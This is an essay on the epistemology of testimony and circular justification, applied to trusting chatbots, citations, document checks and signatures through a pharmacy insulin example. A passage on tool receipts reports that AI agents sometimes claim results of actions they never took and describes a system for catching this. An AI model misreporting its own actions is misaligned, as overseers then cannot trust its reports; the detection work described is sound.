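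Wright's reply seems to me reasonable for eyesight, where nobody has a better option or can put a sensible number on the risk. It is much less persuasive for assumptions whose risk people can measure. If two in every hundred thermometers are faulty, an assistant who ignores this is overconfident, whatever the status of the evidence. A month of readings between 2 and 8 °C doesn't reduce the risk, because a thermometer that reads four degrees low will do so all month. When an inspector asks how the pharmacy knows that its insulin stayed cold, she is asking it to make a claim, and Wright's reply doesn't defend making such claims. The pharmacy could give her a better answer by checking that the thermometer reads 0 °C in melting crushed ice.

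## Trusting a speaker or a document

The pharmacy can test its thermometer in a bowl of ice, but it has no practical way to test whether an opened vial of insulin keeps for 28 days at room temperature, because that would take a laboratory, a stock of vials and at least a month. The staff believe the figure because it is in the manufacturer's leaflet, and whoever wrote the leaflet probably got it from colleagues. Philosophers call this testimony, meaning anything people accept because someone else said or wrote it. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes David Hume's remark that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful than reasoning from other people's reports, and that such reasoning is even necessary to human life.

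Almost everyone agrees that people learn from testimony, but they disagree about whether a hearer needs evidence that the speaker tends to be right. Reductionists think the hearer does, and hold that testimony justifies a belief only through perception, memory and inference. Anti-reductionists think that hearers have a default right to believe what people tell them, much as moderate foundationalists think that people have a default right to trust what they see.

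### Hume's track record and Coady's objection

Hume thought that we believe witnesses and historians because "we are accustomed to find a conformity" between their reports and the facts (quoted in Shogenji 2006, *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*). If most of what people have told me has turned out to be right, then what someone tells me now is probably right too. Philosophers call this view global reductionism because it supports trust in testimony as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* adds that any reductionist has to accept that the hearer's reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony.

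C. A. J. Coady argued in 1992 that nobody can meet this condition. Suppose the assistant wants to know whether people usually tell the truth. If it checks Alice's report by asking Bill, someone has to vouch for Bill. That could be Alice, whose own word is in question, or Carly, who would then need Donald to vouch for her, and so on. If the assistant instead counts only reports it has personally compared with the facts, it will have very few. Coady points out that many of us have never seen a baby born and most of us have never examined the circulation of the blood. He finds it absurd to suggest that each of us has done the necessary "field-work". The track record Hume relied on therefore consists mostly of testimony.

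Suppose a person hears 100 factual statements a day for twenty years and checks one a day. They will have checked 7,300 of 730,000 statements, or 1 per cent. This sample is large but not random. If it were random and 95 per cent of the checked statements were right, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point. But the statements people check are about things like whether the shop is open or whether it is raining, and hardly any are about things like what heat does to a hormone in a vial.

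Some reductionists reply that we know enough about human nature to expect honesty, since liars damage their reputations. Shogenji concedes that this only moves the difficulty, because most of what we know about human nature came from other people. His own reply is more ingenious. He treats "testimony is generally credible" as a hypothesis to test, so that nobody has to assume it beforehand. Suppose there is a report of snow in Maine, and later a southbound train comes in with snow on its roof. Write C for the hypothesis that testimony is credible, T for the fact that someone made the report, and N for the snow on the roof. Then it is a law of probability that

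if P(N | C and T) > P(N | T), then P(C | N and T) > P(C | T)

In words, if credible testimony would make the snowy roof more likely, seeing the snowy roof makes it more likely that testimony is credible.

One objection is that we know only from other people that southbound trains come from Maine. Shogenji answers that the observer has heard people say this, and that its truth becomes part of the hypothesis being tested. Suppose that after such a report, 60 per cent of southbound trains will have snow on them if testimony is credible, and 10 per cent if it isn't. Seeing a snowy roof then has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of credibility, which raises even odds to 6 to 1. Most of us make observations like this all day without thinking of them as tests.

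This removes the circularity, but the evidence is still mostly of the wrong kind. Snow on the roof would be just as likely if people were accurate about weather and trains but unreliable about medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a similar objection from Elizabeth Fricker, who thinks it is a mistake to ask whether testimony in general is reliable, because people are much more reliable on some subjects than on others. Shogenji makes a good case that ordinary experience supports ordinary reports, but the pharmacy needs more specific evidence before it can rely on a leaflet.

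### A default right to believe

In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, with some sense of when not to believe it. Modern anti-reductionists turn this into the principle that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker unless the hearer has an unanswered reason to think the report is false or unlikely to be true. Coady, who holds a view of this kind, thinks that we plainly do learn from others and that, since the reduction fails, our right to believe them can't depend on it.

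In 1993, Tyler Burge argued instead that a message we can understand is normally a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources normally produce truths. He concluded that we may accept what we understand unless we have stronger reasons not to. This would explain why a visitor to a strange city can ask a passer-by for directions and simply follow them.

The standard objection is that a default right makes people gullible. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook in which they report, in what looks like English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but believing it would be silly because there is no reason to believe it either. Aliens might keep notebooks for jokes or for practising their handwriting. Some anti-reductionists answer that hearers must also stay alert for signs of trouble. This helps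 only if people can recognise the signs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes psychological evidence that people are not very good at spotting false statements. Other researchers dispute this evidence.

### Judging one speaker at a time

Fricker instead defends local reductionism, the view that a hearer needs grounds for trusting this speaker on this occasion. She counts speakers as trustworthy if they are sincere (they believe what they assert) and competent (what they sincerely assert on the subject would be true). To judge this, the hearer looks for the best explanation of why the speaker said it. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, repeats her example of a friend who reports seeing flying saucers. The friend may be joking, mistaken, unwell or right, and only the last explanation gives the hearer a reason to believe in the saucers.

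This largely avoids Coady's objection. The assistant can learn from experience that one particular pharmacist is careful, without having a view about people in general. But this view seems to leave out small children, who have too little experience to assess their parents, and the visitor asking for directions, who knows nothing about the passer-by. Fricker handles the visitor's case by making trust the default on certain subjects, provided the hearer watches the speaker critically. Shogenji observes that this makes her view hard to distinguish from anti-reductionism.

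Lackey defends a position between the two sides that she calls dualism. In DuVall's summary, it has six conditions. The hearer must believe the claim because of what the speaker said, and must be a reliable or properly functioning recipient of testimony. The testimony must be reliable, and the surroundings must be suitable for receiving reliable testimony. The hearer must also have no unanswered reason for doubt and some positive reason for belief. The positive reason can be fairly weak because the speaker's actual reliability also helps justify the belief, but requiring one still excludes the notebook.

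Her condition about surroundings rules out cases where the hearer gets the truth only by luck. For example, Marvin asks a man called Alfred which city he is in, and Alfred truthfully answers that it is Smithville. Everyone else in Smithville would have lied. Alfred is reliable, but Marvin got the truth only because he happened to ask him. An assistant who happens to pull the one current leaflet out of a folder of old ones is lucky in the same way.

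Lackey's view handles the regress better than either of its rivals. It requires hearers to have only reasons that they can actually get, and its other conditions concern facts about the speaker and the surroundings that hold whether or not anybody has checked them. The drawback is that a hearer can do everything right and still lack justification because the folder was unreliable.

### When the speaker is a language model

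The customer who asked about insulin got "28 days" from a chatbot. Fricker's test begins with sincerity, which requires belief, and a chatbot may have no beliefs. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that language models have no beliefs or intentions, but that their outputs still function as claims to knowledge, so people can criticise them for being more confident than the evidence allows. Its example is a model that says a package will arrive on Tuesday without access to tracking data. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that models cannot learn or understand causal relations, so they cannot understand other minds, and so they cannot perform speech acts such as asserting. The first premise looks doubtful now that models routinely find faults in programs by changing something and seeing what happens.

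*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes a proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein that we should attribute beliefs to a model only if certain internal states meet standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Under this proposal, a model's own statement that it believes something would not be enough. Its explanations may not help much either. In Chacón Sartori's *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), models chose settings for a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, and explained their choices. The choices worked more often than the explanations were right, by 31 percentage points. When models tuned the settings for training another model, the explanations were right more often than the choices worked, by 30 points. The explanations were equally coherent in both tasks. The study covered only these two tasks,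 and the combined 61-point difference has a confidence interval from about 33 to 91, but the result is a reason for caution about judging a chatbot's answer by asking it to explain itself.

People might still be able to learn from models even if models have no beliefs. Lackey has a case for this as well, which the blog *sotto voce* retells. Because of a brain injury, a woman called Bertha mistakes one animal for another and also misreports what she thinks, in such a way that the two errors cancel out. She takes a deer for a horse, for example, and then tells people that she saw a deer. Her beliefs are wrong and she is insincere, but her statements are true, and someone who knows her record can learn about deer from them. Lackey concludes that we learn from people's words, not their beliefs.

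In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that machines can't assert anything because they can't be responsible for their actions. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something is an action that commits the speaker to defending it. Only someone who can be responsible for their actions can make such a commitment. They conclude that a machine's outputs can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them.

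The last step of Sparrow and Flenady's argument is the weak one. A thermometer can't take responsibility for its readings, but they are still evidence. When the pharmacy's AI judge approved an answer, the odds that it was correct rose from 4:1 to 19:1, without anyone having to stand behind the approval. Sparrow and Flenady might reply that people stand behind instruments by making and calibrating them, but then the calibration seems to be what makes the readings evidence. Their argument is better at showing that chatbots lack a familiar basis for trust. One ordinary reason to believe a pharmacist is that pharmacists can lose their licence for giving dangerous advice, and a chatbot has no licence. *AI assertion* likewise requires an asserter to be open to sanction, and also to produce outputs whose function is to describe things.

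Burge's argument for a default right is also much weaker here. Language models produce intelligible text whether or not it is true, so the intelligibility of a message is weaker evidence about its source than it was in 1993. Shogenji argues that anyone who has learned to understand other people must already have plenty of evidence that they are credible, since learning the word "bitter" means noticing that speakers use it when they taste bitter things. If that is right, a customer who understands the chatbot has evidence about the credibility of the people who taught them English, but that is not evidence about the chatbot.

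DuVall applies the theories to models and finds that models fail each one. Under Fricker's test, the customer lacks the usual clues, such as tone of voice or a motive to lie. Under a default right to believe what one is told, the customer can always find a reason for doubt in the way the model picks likely continuations of a text. Under Lackey's view, models have been wrong on so many subjects that consulting one resembles asking for directions in Smithville. Yet DuVall also finds that a model can meet eight of eleven marks of credible expertise, including a good track record. So someone could regard a model as a credible expert on medicines without being justified in believing what it tells them in ordinary conversation, which DuVall admits is awkward.

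The comparison with Smithville is the easiest part to resist. It relies on studies of models from 2023 to 2025, and a customer who uses one particular model with a good record on medicines isn't picking a stranger out of a crowd of liars. A longer good record also reduces the worry about how models produce text. DuVall imagines two laboratories with equally accurate results, one of which makes all its decisions with a toy fortune-telling ball, and says we should trust the careful one more. Most people would agree, but perhaps because they don't believe the other laboratory's luck could last.

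Others think the usual theories need only small changes. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people already treat a model's factual claims as testimony, since they check them, trust them more on some subjects than on others, and look for corroboration. Careful users do this, but a common practice can still be a mistake. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* proposes treating AI as if it were a human testifier where that helps answer questions about its role in how people share knowledge. Freiman (2024) prefers a new category, "AI-testimony", for output that has propositional content, that no other human directly helped generate or deliver, and that people experience as similar to a human's. A false answer about insulin can meet all these conditions, so the label doesn't help the customer decide what to believe.

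Ted Mark makes a more useful suggestion in an abstract for a conference at UC Irvine (2026). He treats a language model as a source of indirect reports about what some speaker would say. Among his conditions for a justified belief are that this speaker is an authority on the subject, that the speaker somewhere asserts the claim, and that the model reliably reports what the speaker asserts. On this account, the customer should trust the manufacturer. The chatbot only has to pass on what the manufacturer wrote, and someone can check whether it did.

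### What would make trust in a model well placed

In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) distinguishes derivative from live answerability, which explains why such a check matters. A model trained on text has derivative answerability because it inherits the effects of corrections that people made before its training. If chemists found an error in an old storage time and later leaflets fixed it, the model may have learned the better figure. An answer has live answerability if a new discrepancy between the claim and the facts can still affect it. Reynolds gives the example "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A calibrated instrument might produce this sentence, with logs and standards that would expose a mistake, or a model might produce it because figures like that often occur in such reports. The sentence means the same in both cases, but a change in the sample would change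 the figure only in the first.

Suppose the manufacturer runs new tests and shortens the storage time from 42 days to 28. A model that can't access current documents will keep giving the old figure, however sensibly it reasons. If it can look up the new leaflet, it can give the new figure. Reynolds predicts that retrieving documents will help most when the model lacks access to a record, and that sampling several answers and comparing them will help most when the problem is incoherence. He offers this prediction as a way to test his distinctions, not as an experimental result.

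Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, propose that AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals with little human input, should meet three requirements to deserve trust. They should be demonstrably competent, make falsifiable claims, and behave with intellectual virtue, all supported by technical records of where information came from. The requirement for falsifiable claims is the easiest for a customer to use. If an agent answers "28 days, according to section 5 of the leaflet" instead of just "28 days", the customer knows where to look for a mistake. Competence is harder to demonstrate, because somebody has to run the demonstration and decide what counts as a correct answer, as the product manager did in an afternoon.

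### Checking an answer claim by claim

The pharmacy decides to check its chatbot's answers against documents. Suppose a customer asks about a product called Brand A, and the chatbot answers, "Opened Brand A insulin keeps for 28 days at room temperature. Don't let it get warmer than 30 °C. After that, you can go on using it if it still looks clear." A typical checking system works in four steps.

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. Here there are three, about the 28 days, the 30 °C and the clear liquid.
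2. A search program looks through a collection of documents, in this case the folder of leaflets, and returns the few passages that best match each claim.
3. Another model compares each claim with its passages and decides whether they support it, contradict it or do neither.
4. The system reports the result. It marks the first two claims "supported" and the third "not supported", and the pharmacy deletes the third.

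This is an improvement, since the deleted sentence could have hurt somebody, but each step can go wrong. If the splitter drops the words "Brand A", the leaflet for another product may support the claim, since some insulins keep for 42 days or longer. The search may return a passage about unopened vials. The model in the third step may miss a "not". Ordinary software can settle some narrower points exactly, such as whether a quoted sentence occurs in the leaflet or whether a document's number exists in a register. It usually takes judgment to decide whether a passage supports a claim that is worded differently.

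Even if every step works perfectly, "supported" means only that a page backs the claim, and the page may still be false. If the folder still contains the leaflet from before the new tests, the system will mark "42 days" as supported and "28 days" as contradicted, and both verdicts will correctly describe the leaflet. The system will also mark a true claim as unsupported if no leaflet mentions it. Verification ends at the folder, because the system checks the answer against the leaflets and nothing checks the leaflets themselves.

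Suppose the system marks 100 claims as "supported". The leaflets really do support 95 of them, and 90 per cent of what the leaflets state is still right, so 85.5 of those claims are true. If 2 of the 5 wrongly marked claims also happen to be true, the total is 87.5. A perfect support test would raise this only to 90. If the pharmacy kept the imperfect test but replaced its old leaflets, so that 99 per cent of what they stated was right, about 96 claims would be true. With these invented figures, an afternoon spent updating the folder would improve accuracy more than a better model would.

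The pharmacy could also check the leaflets against the medicines regulator's database and stop there. The database is a better end point because the regulator has its own inspectors and a reason to correct mistakes. If the system can search the whole web, the end point is whatever pages the search engine happens to return.

### How often cited pages support the answer

Many AI answers now come with citations, and researchers have measured their quality in two ways. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) defines citation recall as the share of checkable sentences that are fully supported by their citations, and citation precision as the share of citations that support the sentence they belong to. A 2023 test of four AI search engines found a recall of 51.5 per cent and a precision of 74.5 per cent, which mostly shows how poor the citations were at the start.

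Later results are better but not reassuring. Kevin Wu and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that when GPT-4o answered medical questions with web search, its sources failed to support about 30 per cent of its statements. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. In *FACTUM* (2026), Dassen, Kotula and colleagues had two small Llama models write long reports from up to 15 documents. The 3-billion-parameter model produced 93 unsupported citations out of 301 (31 per cent), and the 8-billion-parameter model produced 107 out of 572 (19 per cent). Another language model judged whether these citations were supported, after a comparison with human assessors on 100 cases. All three models tested are far behind those of late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models make such errors.

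Dassen and colleagues also illustrate an easily overlooked error, in which a model gives a correct fact but cites the wrong document for it. The error harms only readers who follow the link, because they find conflicting information and may abandon a true belief. Most readers probably don't follow it. Earlier studies that Dassen and colleagues cite found that people trust a text more when it has citations, or more of them, whether or not the citations support the text.

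The sources that AI search engines cite also change from day to day. Martinez describes a 2026 study of four engines over 45 days, in which the sources cited for the same question had an average overlap between days of roughly 0.34 to 0.42 (the number of sources on both lists divided by the number on at least one). Two lists of ten that shared five or six sources would overlap about that much. A customer who asks on Tuesday may therefore be relying on quite different pages from one who asked on Monday.

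AI wrote some of the cited pages. The company Originality.ai reported in 2025 that about 10 per cent of the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews, for some 29,000 questions on subjects such as health and money, were AI-generated. It classified the pages with a detector that it sells, which is another source that needs checking. In January 2026 the *Guardian* found that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a language model, nine times in answering more than a dozen questions. Marchal and colleagues mention an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 per cent of recent US news articles. A page written by a model isn't necessarily false, but it may rest on nothing except the kind of text that the citation was supposed to check.

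Publishers have also noticed that they can influence what AI systems cite. In an experiment that Martinez describes, researchers gave GPT-3.5 five web pages for each question and rewrote one of them. Adding quotations to a page raised its average share of the answer, weighted by position, from 19.3 to 27.2 per cent. Adding statistics raised it to 25.2 per cent. The experiment did not strictly require the additions to be true. The results suggest that a model may draw more on a page because it looks well sourced. They don't show that quotations help a page to be found, because the researchers supplied the pages.

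### Citations that lead back to themselves

A citation can also be worthless when the cited page exists, supports the claim exactly and comes from a respectable newspaper. Eric Randall described such a case in the *New Yorker* in 2014. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a seventeen-year-old student from New York, edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal is also called the Brazilian aardvark. He gave no source because he had made up the name after he and his brother mistook some coatis for aardvarks on a trip to Brazil.

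The edit stayed, and over the next few years the name appeared in the *Independent*, the *Daily Mail* and a book from a university press. By the time Randall wrote about it, the Wikipedia article cited a 2010 *Telegraph* article for the name. A search found no uses of the phrase from before the edit. The cartoonist Randall Munroe had already named this process "citogenesis" in 2011.

Anyone who checked the citation would have found that the *Telegraph* did use the name. A claim-by-claim system would have marked the sentence "supported", and it could have found several more supporting pages if its collection included the other newspapers. If they all took the name from Wikipedia, they add almost no evidence beyond Breves's word. The chain runs from the encyclopedia to the newspaper and back to an earlier version of the encyclopedia, where a teenager had added the name as a joke. The citation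 doesn't show that last step, so the name appears to rest on what the newspaper's reporter knew.

Enough people copied the name "Brazilian aardvark" that some of them really did start to call the animal that, so publishing the sentence made it a little truer. But an invented storage time for insulin doesn't become safe when other websites copy it.

AI systems can complete such a loop without anyone playing a joke. A chatbot gives a wrong storage time, a website publishes it, and a second chatbot cites the website. If the website doesn't give a source for the figure, the reader has less to go on than with Wikipedia, where a public edit history shows the date of every change, including the dates that exposed Breves.

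### What signatures and tool receipts prove

Digital signatures look like a remedy because they connect a document to its issuer. The manufacturer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. To sign a leaflet, it computes a short fingerprint of the file and uses the private key to turn the fingerprint into a signature. The pharmacy computes the fingerprint again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. If anyone has changed "28" to "82" since the leaflet was signed, the signature won't match.

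A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. To conclude that the manufacturer issued it, the pharmacy also needs to know that the key belongs to the manufacturer and that nobody has stolen it. Usually another organisation certifies the owner of a key by signing a statement about it, and a third may certify that organisation. The series ends with a few certificates that came installed on the pharmacy's computer and that the staff have almost certainly never looked at.

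A signature also doesn't show that the contents are true or up to date. The leaflet with the old storage time may have a valid signature from the manufacturer, and the *Telegraph* could have signed its article about the coati. Signatures are still useful against forgery, and a signature with a trustworthy date can help show who published a claim first. They also partly provide what Sparrow and Flenady wanted, because they identify somebody the customer can ask to answer for the claim, although signing a file is not the same as promising that it is right.

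AI agents sometimes report the results of actions they never took. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system for catching this. When the model requests a mailbox search or a sensor reading, an ordinary program carries it out. The program then writes a receipt with the name of the tool, the time, and fingerprints of the request and the result, and seals it with a code that depends on a secret key the model never sees. If the model claims to have read a fridge thermometer and there is no receipt, the system can flag the claim.

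In a test with 1,800 constructed scenarios, Basu's system caught 91 per cent of the errors planted in the model's responses and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the clean responses. Claims with its top label, "Fully Verified", were correct 98.7 per cent of the time. Basu attributes most of the remaining 1.3 per cent to tools that returned wrong data, which the system isn't designed to notice. The tools in the test were simulated, so that figure is little guide to how often a real sensor is wrong. The design as printed also has a small gap. Basu writes that changing the receipt's count of the results a tool returned would invalidate the seal, but the formula for the seal leaves that count out.

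Basu compares receipts with zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing anything else about the computation. These proofs take minutes per request, while checking against receipts adds about a hundredth of a second. They also prove only that the model ran as intended, and a model can do that and still give a false answer. A receipt instead shows that the program called the tool and what the tool returned, but not whether the result was correct or the model reasoned well from it.

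Suppose an inspector asks the pharmacy's agent for the temperature of the insulin fridge. The agent reads the thermometer that the owner adjusted to match one that was three degrees low. It reports 6 °C with a valid receipt, but the fridge is at 9 °C and the insulin is too warm. The receipt protects the inspector from a model that invents readings, but not from a bad thermometer or from the pharmacy itself. Basu's seal uses the same secret key to make and check receipts, so anyone at the pharmacy with the key can produce a receipt for any temperature. A thermometer that signed its readings with a private key locked inside it would make forging receipts much harder, but the inspector would then have to trust the company that built it.

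## Sources that vouch for themselves

An inspector who doubts a thermometer could ask the company that built it, but the company would say that it works. Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, because he will say yes either way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts that Reid was criticizing the attempt to show by reasoning that reason can be trusted. An argument is epistemically circular when the person making it relies on a source to argue that the same source is reliable. The inspector can avoid this by testing the thermometer in ice water, but it is hard to see what else anyone could consult to check eyesight or memory.

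### Checking perception against perception

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examined the simplest argument of this type. Collect a large sample of beliefs that people formed by using their senses, and record whether each one was true:

- At 9.00 Ann formed the perceptual belief that there was a goldfinch outside the window, and there was a goldfinch outside the window.
- At 9.05 Ben formed the perceptual belief that the kettle was boiling, and the kettle was boiling.

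We could list beliefs formed by perception and record whether each is true. If, say, 97 per cent turn out to be true, we conclude by ordinary induction that perception is reliable. But checking the beliefs itself requires perception, since somebody has to look out of the window or at a photograph. Astronomers worked out where Neptune must be before they had seen it, and a sufficiently advanced ecology might do the same for goldfinches, but it would still depend on observations. Arguing that perception lets us predict events, or that different observers agree, doesn't help, because we find out that a prediction came true by looking and that other people agree with us by listening to them.

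Alston calls a source "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

"Perception is reliable" isn't one of the argument's premises, so the argument isn't circular in the crudest sense. The person making it assumes this only in practice, by taking each look at face value. Alston thinks the premises can therefore be justified. If a principle like Huemer's is right, appearances justify perceptual beliefs by default, so people don't first need a justified belief that perception is reliable. They can collect the record and then draw the conclusion, which gains a justification it didn't have before.

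BonJour and others would also require a justified belief that the source is reliable. Alston replies that this would lead to an endless series of further requirements. If a clear look at the goldfinch isn't enough without a justified belief that clear looks are reliable, then the look and that belief together shouldn't be enough without a justified belief that the combination is reliable, and so on. If we can stop adding requirements at some point, we may as well stop at the clear look.

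But the argument can't settle a doubt about perception, because anyone who seriously distrusted their senses would reject every line of the record. Alston thinks it can still help someone who relies on their eyes and merely wonders whether this is reasonable. That person already accepts the premises and can now give a reason for something they had only taken for granted.

The argument stops helping if the person goes on to ask whether its premises are justified. To show that they are, the person needs the principle about appearances, which Alston thinks is true only if perception is reliable. They then have to use the conclusion as a premise after all. People may be justified in trusting a basic source, but they can't have what Alston calls "full reflective assurance", in which an argument supports every premise they used. By 1993 he was more critical of his own argument, calling it "a stone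 instead of bread". If gazing into a crystal ball is reliable, its record can show that too, so an argument of this kind doesn't help anyone tell good sources from bad ones.

### A gauge with a perfect record

Jonathan Vogel's example from 2000 is about a source that isn't basic. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that is in fact reliable, but she has no evidence about that either way. She looks at it and reasons as follows:

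1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full.
3. So on this occasion the gauge is right.

Her only reason for the second line is the gauge. She does the same every day, whatever the reading, and after some weeks she has a long record with no errors. She concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and nearly everyone agrees that she has learned nothing about the gauge.

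It is hard to say which step was wrong. If a reliable process is enough for justification, as reliabilists hold, then Roxanne is justified in believing the first line because her eyes are reliable and the second because the gauge is. The third follows from them. Vogel concluded that reliabilism is false. Rejecting the induction at the end would not remove the problem, because Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* gives a version without it. In that version, Roxanne knows that her gauge is either always right or always wrong, so she can deduce from a single reading that it is always right.

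Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem extends beyond reliabilism to any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. He called it the problem of easy knowledge. James Van Cleve pointed out that coherentists face the problem too. They can say that Roxanne comes to know the premises and the conclusion at the same moment, but she gets there by exactly the same steps.

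Requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it is the obvious remedy, but it leads back to the problem of the criterion, because they would have to use some source to find out that the first one was reliable. Ancient sceptics raised this problem, and Chisholm later lectured on it. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, describes the same dilemma for perception and the belief that perception is reliable. Philosophers who want to avoid scepticism mostly tolerate some easy knowledge, but Roxanne's record remains a problem for them.

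### What a match is worth

The likelihood ratio shows more clearly what is wrong with her record. To simplify the calculation, suppose the gauge shows only whether the tank is more or less than half full. Either it works and is right 95 per cent of the time, or it is broken and gives random readings that are right half the time.

Roxanne compares the gauge's reading with a belief she copied from that reading. The two will match with probability 1 whether the gauge works or guesses, so the likelihood ratio of a match is 1, and a match doesn't change the odds that the gauge works. A thousand such matches have a combined ratio of 1, so they don't change the odds either.

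Now she buys a dipstick, which is right 90 per cent of the time and whose errors are independent of the gauge's. The two agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, so the probability of a match is

if the gauge works: 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

if the gauge guesses: 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.50

Each match has a ratio of 0.86 / 0.50 = 1.72, and each mismatch 0.14 / 0.50 = 0.28. Over ten days a working gauge will typically produce about nine matches and one mismatch. If Roxanne began with even odds, that result raises them to about 37 to 1 in favour of the gauge.

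Nobody has checked the dipstick either. If it is right with probability *d*, the ratio of a match is 0.1 + 1.8*d*. A dipstick that is right 70 per cent of the time gives 1.36, and one that is right half the time gives 1, so Roxanne needs some reason to think hers does better than chance. The dipstick can be much less accurate than the gauge and still be useful. But if her brother dips the tank for her and reports whatever the gauge shows, a match is again certain and gives her no evidence that the gauge is accurate.

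### Tests that could have failed

Titelbaum objects to Roxanne's procedure because it carries no risk. He calls an investigation of a claim "no-lose" if the person starts without justification for the claim, knows in advance that they won't end up with justification for denying it, and knows in advance that they will end up with justification for believing it if it is true. Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification won't allow such investigations, except in a few odd cases, such as some involving memory loss.

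His example is a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to tell the court true stories of his conquests, or to invent convincing ones if he has none. The jester tells such stories all evening, and every one is true. But it would be absurd to say that the king now has grounds for believing the rumour, since he knew beforehand that he would hear stories like these whether or not it was true.

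In probability theory, the probability of a claim before a test is the average of its probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely those results are. Suppose a gauge is equally likely to work or to give random readings, and the dipstick will match it with probability 0.68. A match raises the probability that the gauge works to about 63 per cent, and a mismatch lowers it to about 22 per cent. The weighted average, 0.68 × 63 + 0.32 × 22, is still 50 per cent, allowing for rounding. A test that can raise the probability must therefore also be able to lower it, and a test with only one possible result can't change it.

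Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and rejected it. He observed that someone who checks whether they are conscious can get only one answer, yet surely knows that they are conscious. Titelbaum replies that this person had justification before checking, so the case doesn't meet his first condition.

According to Melchior, Weisberg named this "the no risk, no gain diagnosis" in 2012. In Melchior's own version, a method that would give the same verdict on a bad source doesn't check that source, although one can know some things without having checked them in this sense. Weisberg also tried to defend reliabilism by rejecting a type of reasoning that the bootstrapping argument depends on. In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) think a blanket rejection is unwarranted and fairly modest restrictions would be enough.

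If the diagnosis is right, a theory of justification must rule out no-lose investigations. Titelbaum finds four ways to do this, all of which a reliabilist will dislike. The theory can deny that anyone is justified in believing anything, or deny that people are always justified in believing what follows from their justified beliefs. It can grant people an unearned entitlement to trust certain sources, as Wright does. Or it can hold that people who lack justification are always in a position to tell that they lack it.

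### How much circularity to tolerate

Michael Bergmann argued in 2004 that some epistemic circularity is harmless. If I have come to doubt my colour vision, the doubt undermines all my beliefs about colours, and I can't remove it with an argument that relies on those beliefs. Bergmann thinks someone who has no such doubt may learn from a circular argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Roxanne doesn't doubt her gauge either. She merely doesn't know whether it is reliable, and her procedure is still worthless.

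This is a fair objection if the defence is meant to cover every circular argument. But Roxanne's record had to come out at 100 per cent. Alston's came out at 97 because a second look can contradict a first. Alvin Goldman similarly argued in 1999 that if vision were randomly unreliable, it would give us masses of inconsistent beliefs, and we would notice. The agreement between one look and the next is therefore some evidence against random faults.

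A source's consistency with itself is no evidence against a steady fault, such as a thermometer reading four degrees low all month. A sceptic who suggests that a demon has deceived us consistently all our lives is describing a steady fault in perception, so more observation won't rule it out.

Alston later relied on practical reasons. In 1993 he argued that we can't investigate anything without some way of forming beliefs, that we can't suspend all belief, and that we would gain nothing by replacing our established ways with new ones, since we couldn't independently defend those either. The sceptic can agree with all of this, because it shows that trusting our senses is sensible without showing that they are accurate. By 2005 Alston had replaced this argument with a simpler view inspired by Wittgenstein's remarks on hinges. According to the encyclopedia, this view may leave us trusting our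 sources blindly, which raises the question of how that would differ from scepticism.

Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure*, argues that epistemically circular arguments are always illegitimate, and *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* concludes that accepting Alston's view has greater drawbacks than he realised. Alston still seems right that a basic source can at best get epistemically circular support. This doesn't justify accepting such support for a fuel gauge, since we can check its readings with a dipstick.

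### Theories that prove their own consistency

The nearest thing in mathematics to a man who declares himself honest is a theory that proves its own consistency. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, applies to theories that contain enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. If such a theory is consistent, it can't prove that it is. The argument runs roughly like this:

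1. Gödel found a way to write a sentence of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "this theory does not prove G".
2. If the theory proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which amounts to proving that G is false. So a consistent theory doesn't prove G.
3. The reasoning in step 2 is simple enough to carry out inside the theory. The theory therefore proves "if this theory is consistent, then G".
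4. If it also proved "this theory is consistent", it would prove G. By step 2, it would then be inconsistent.

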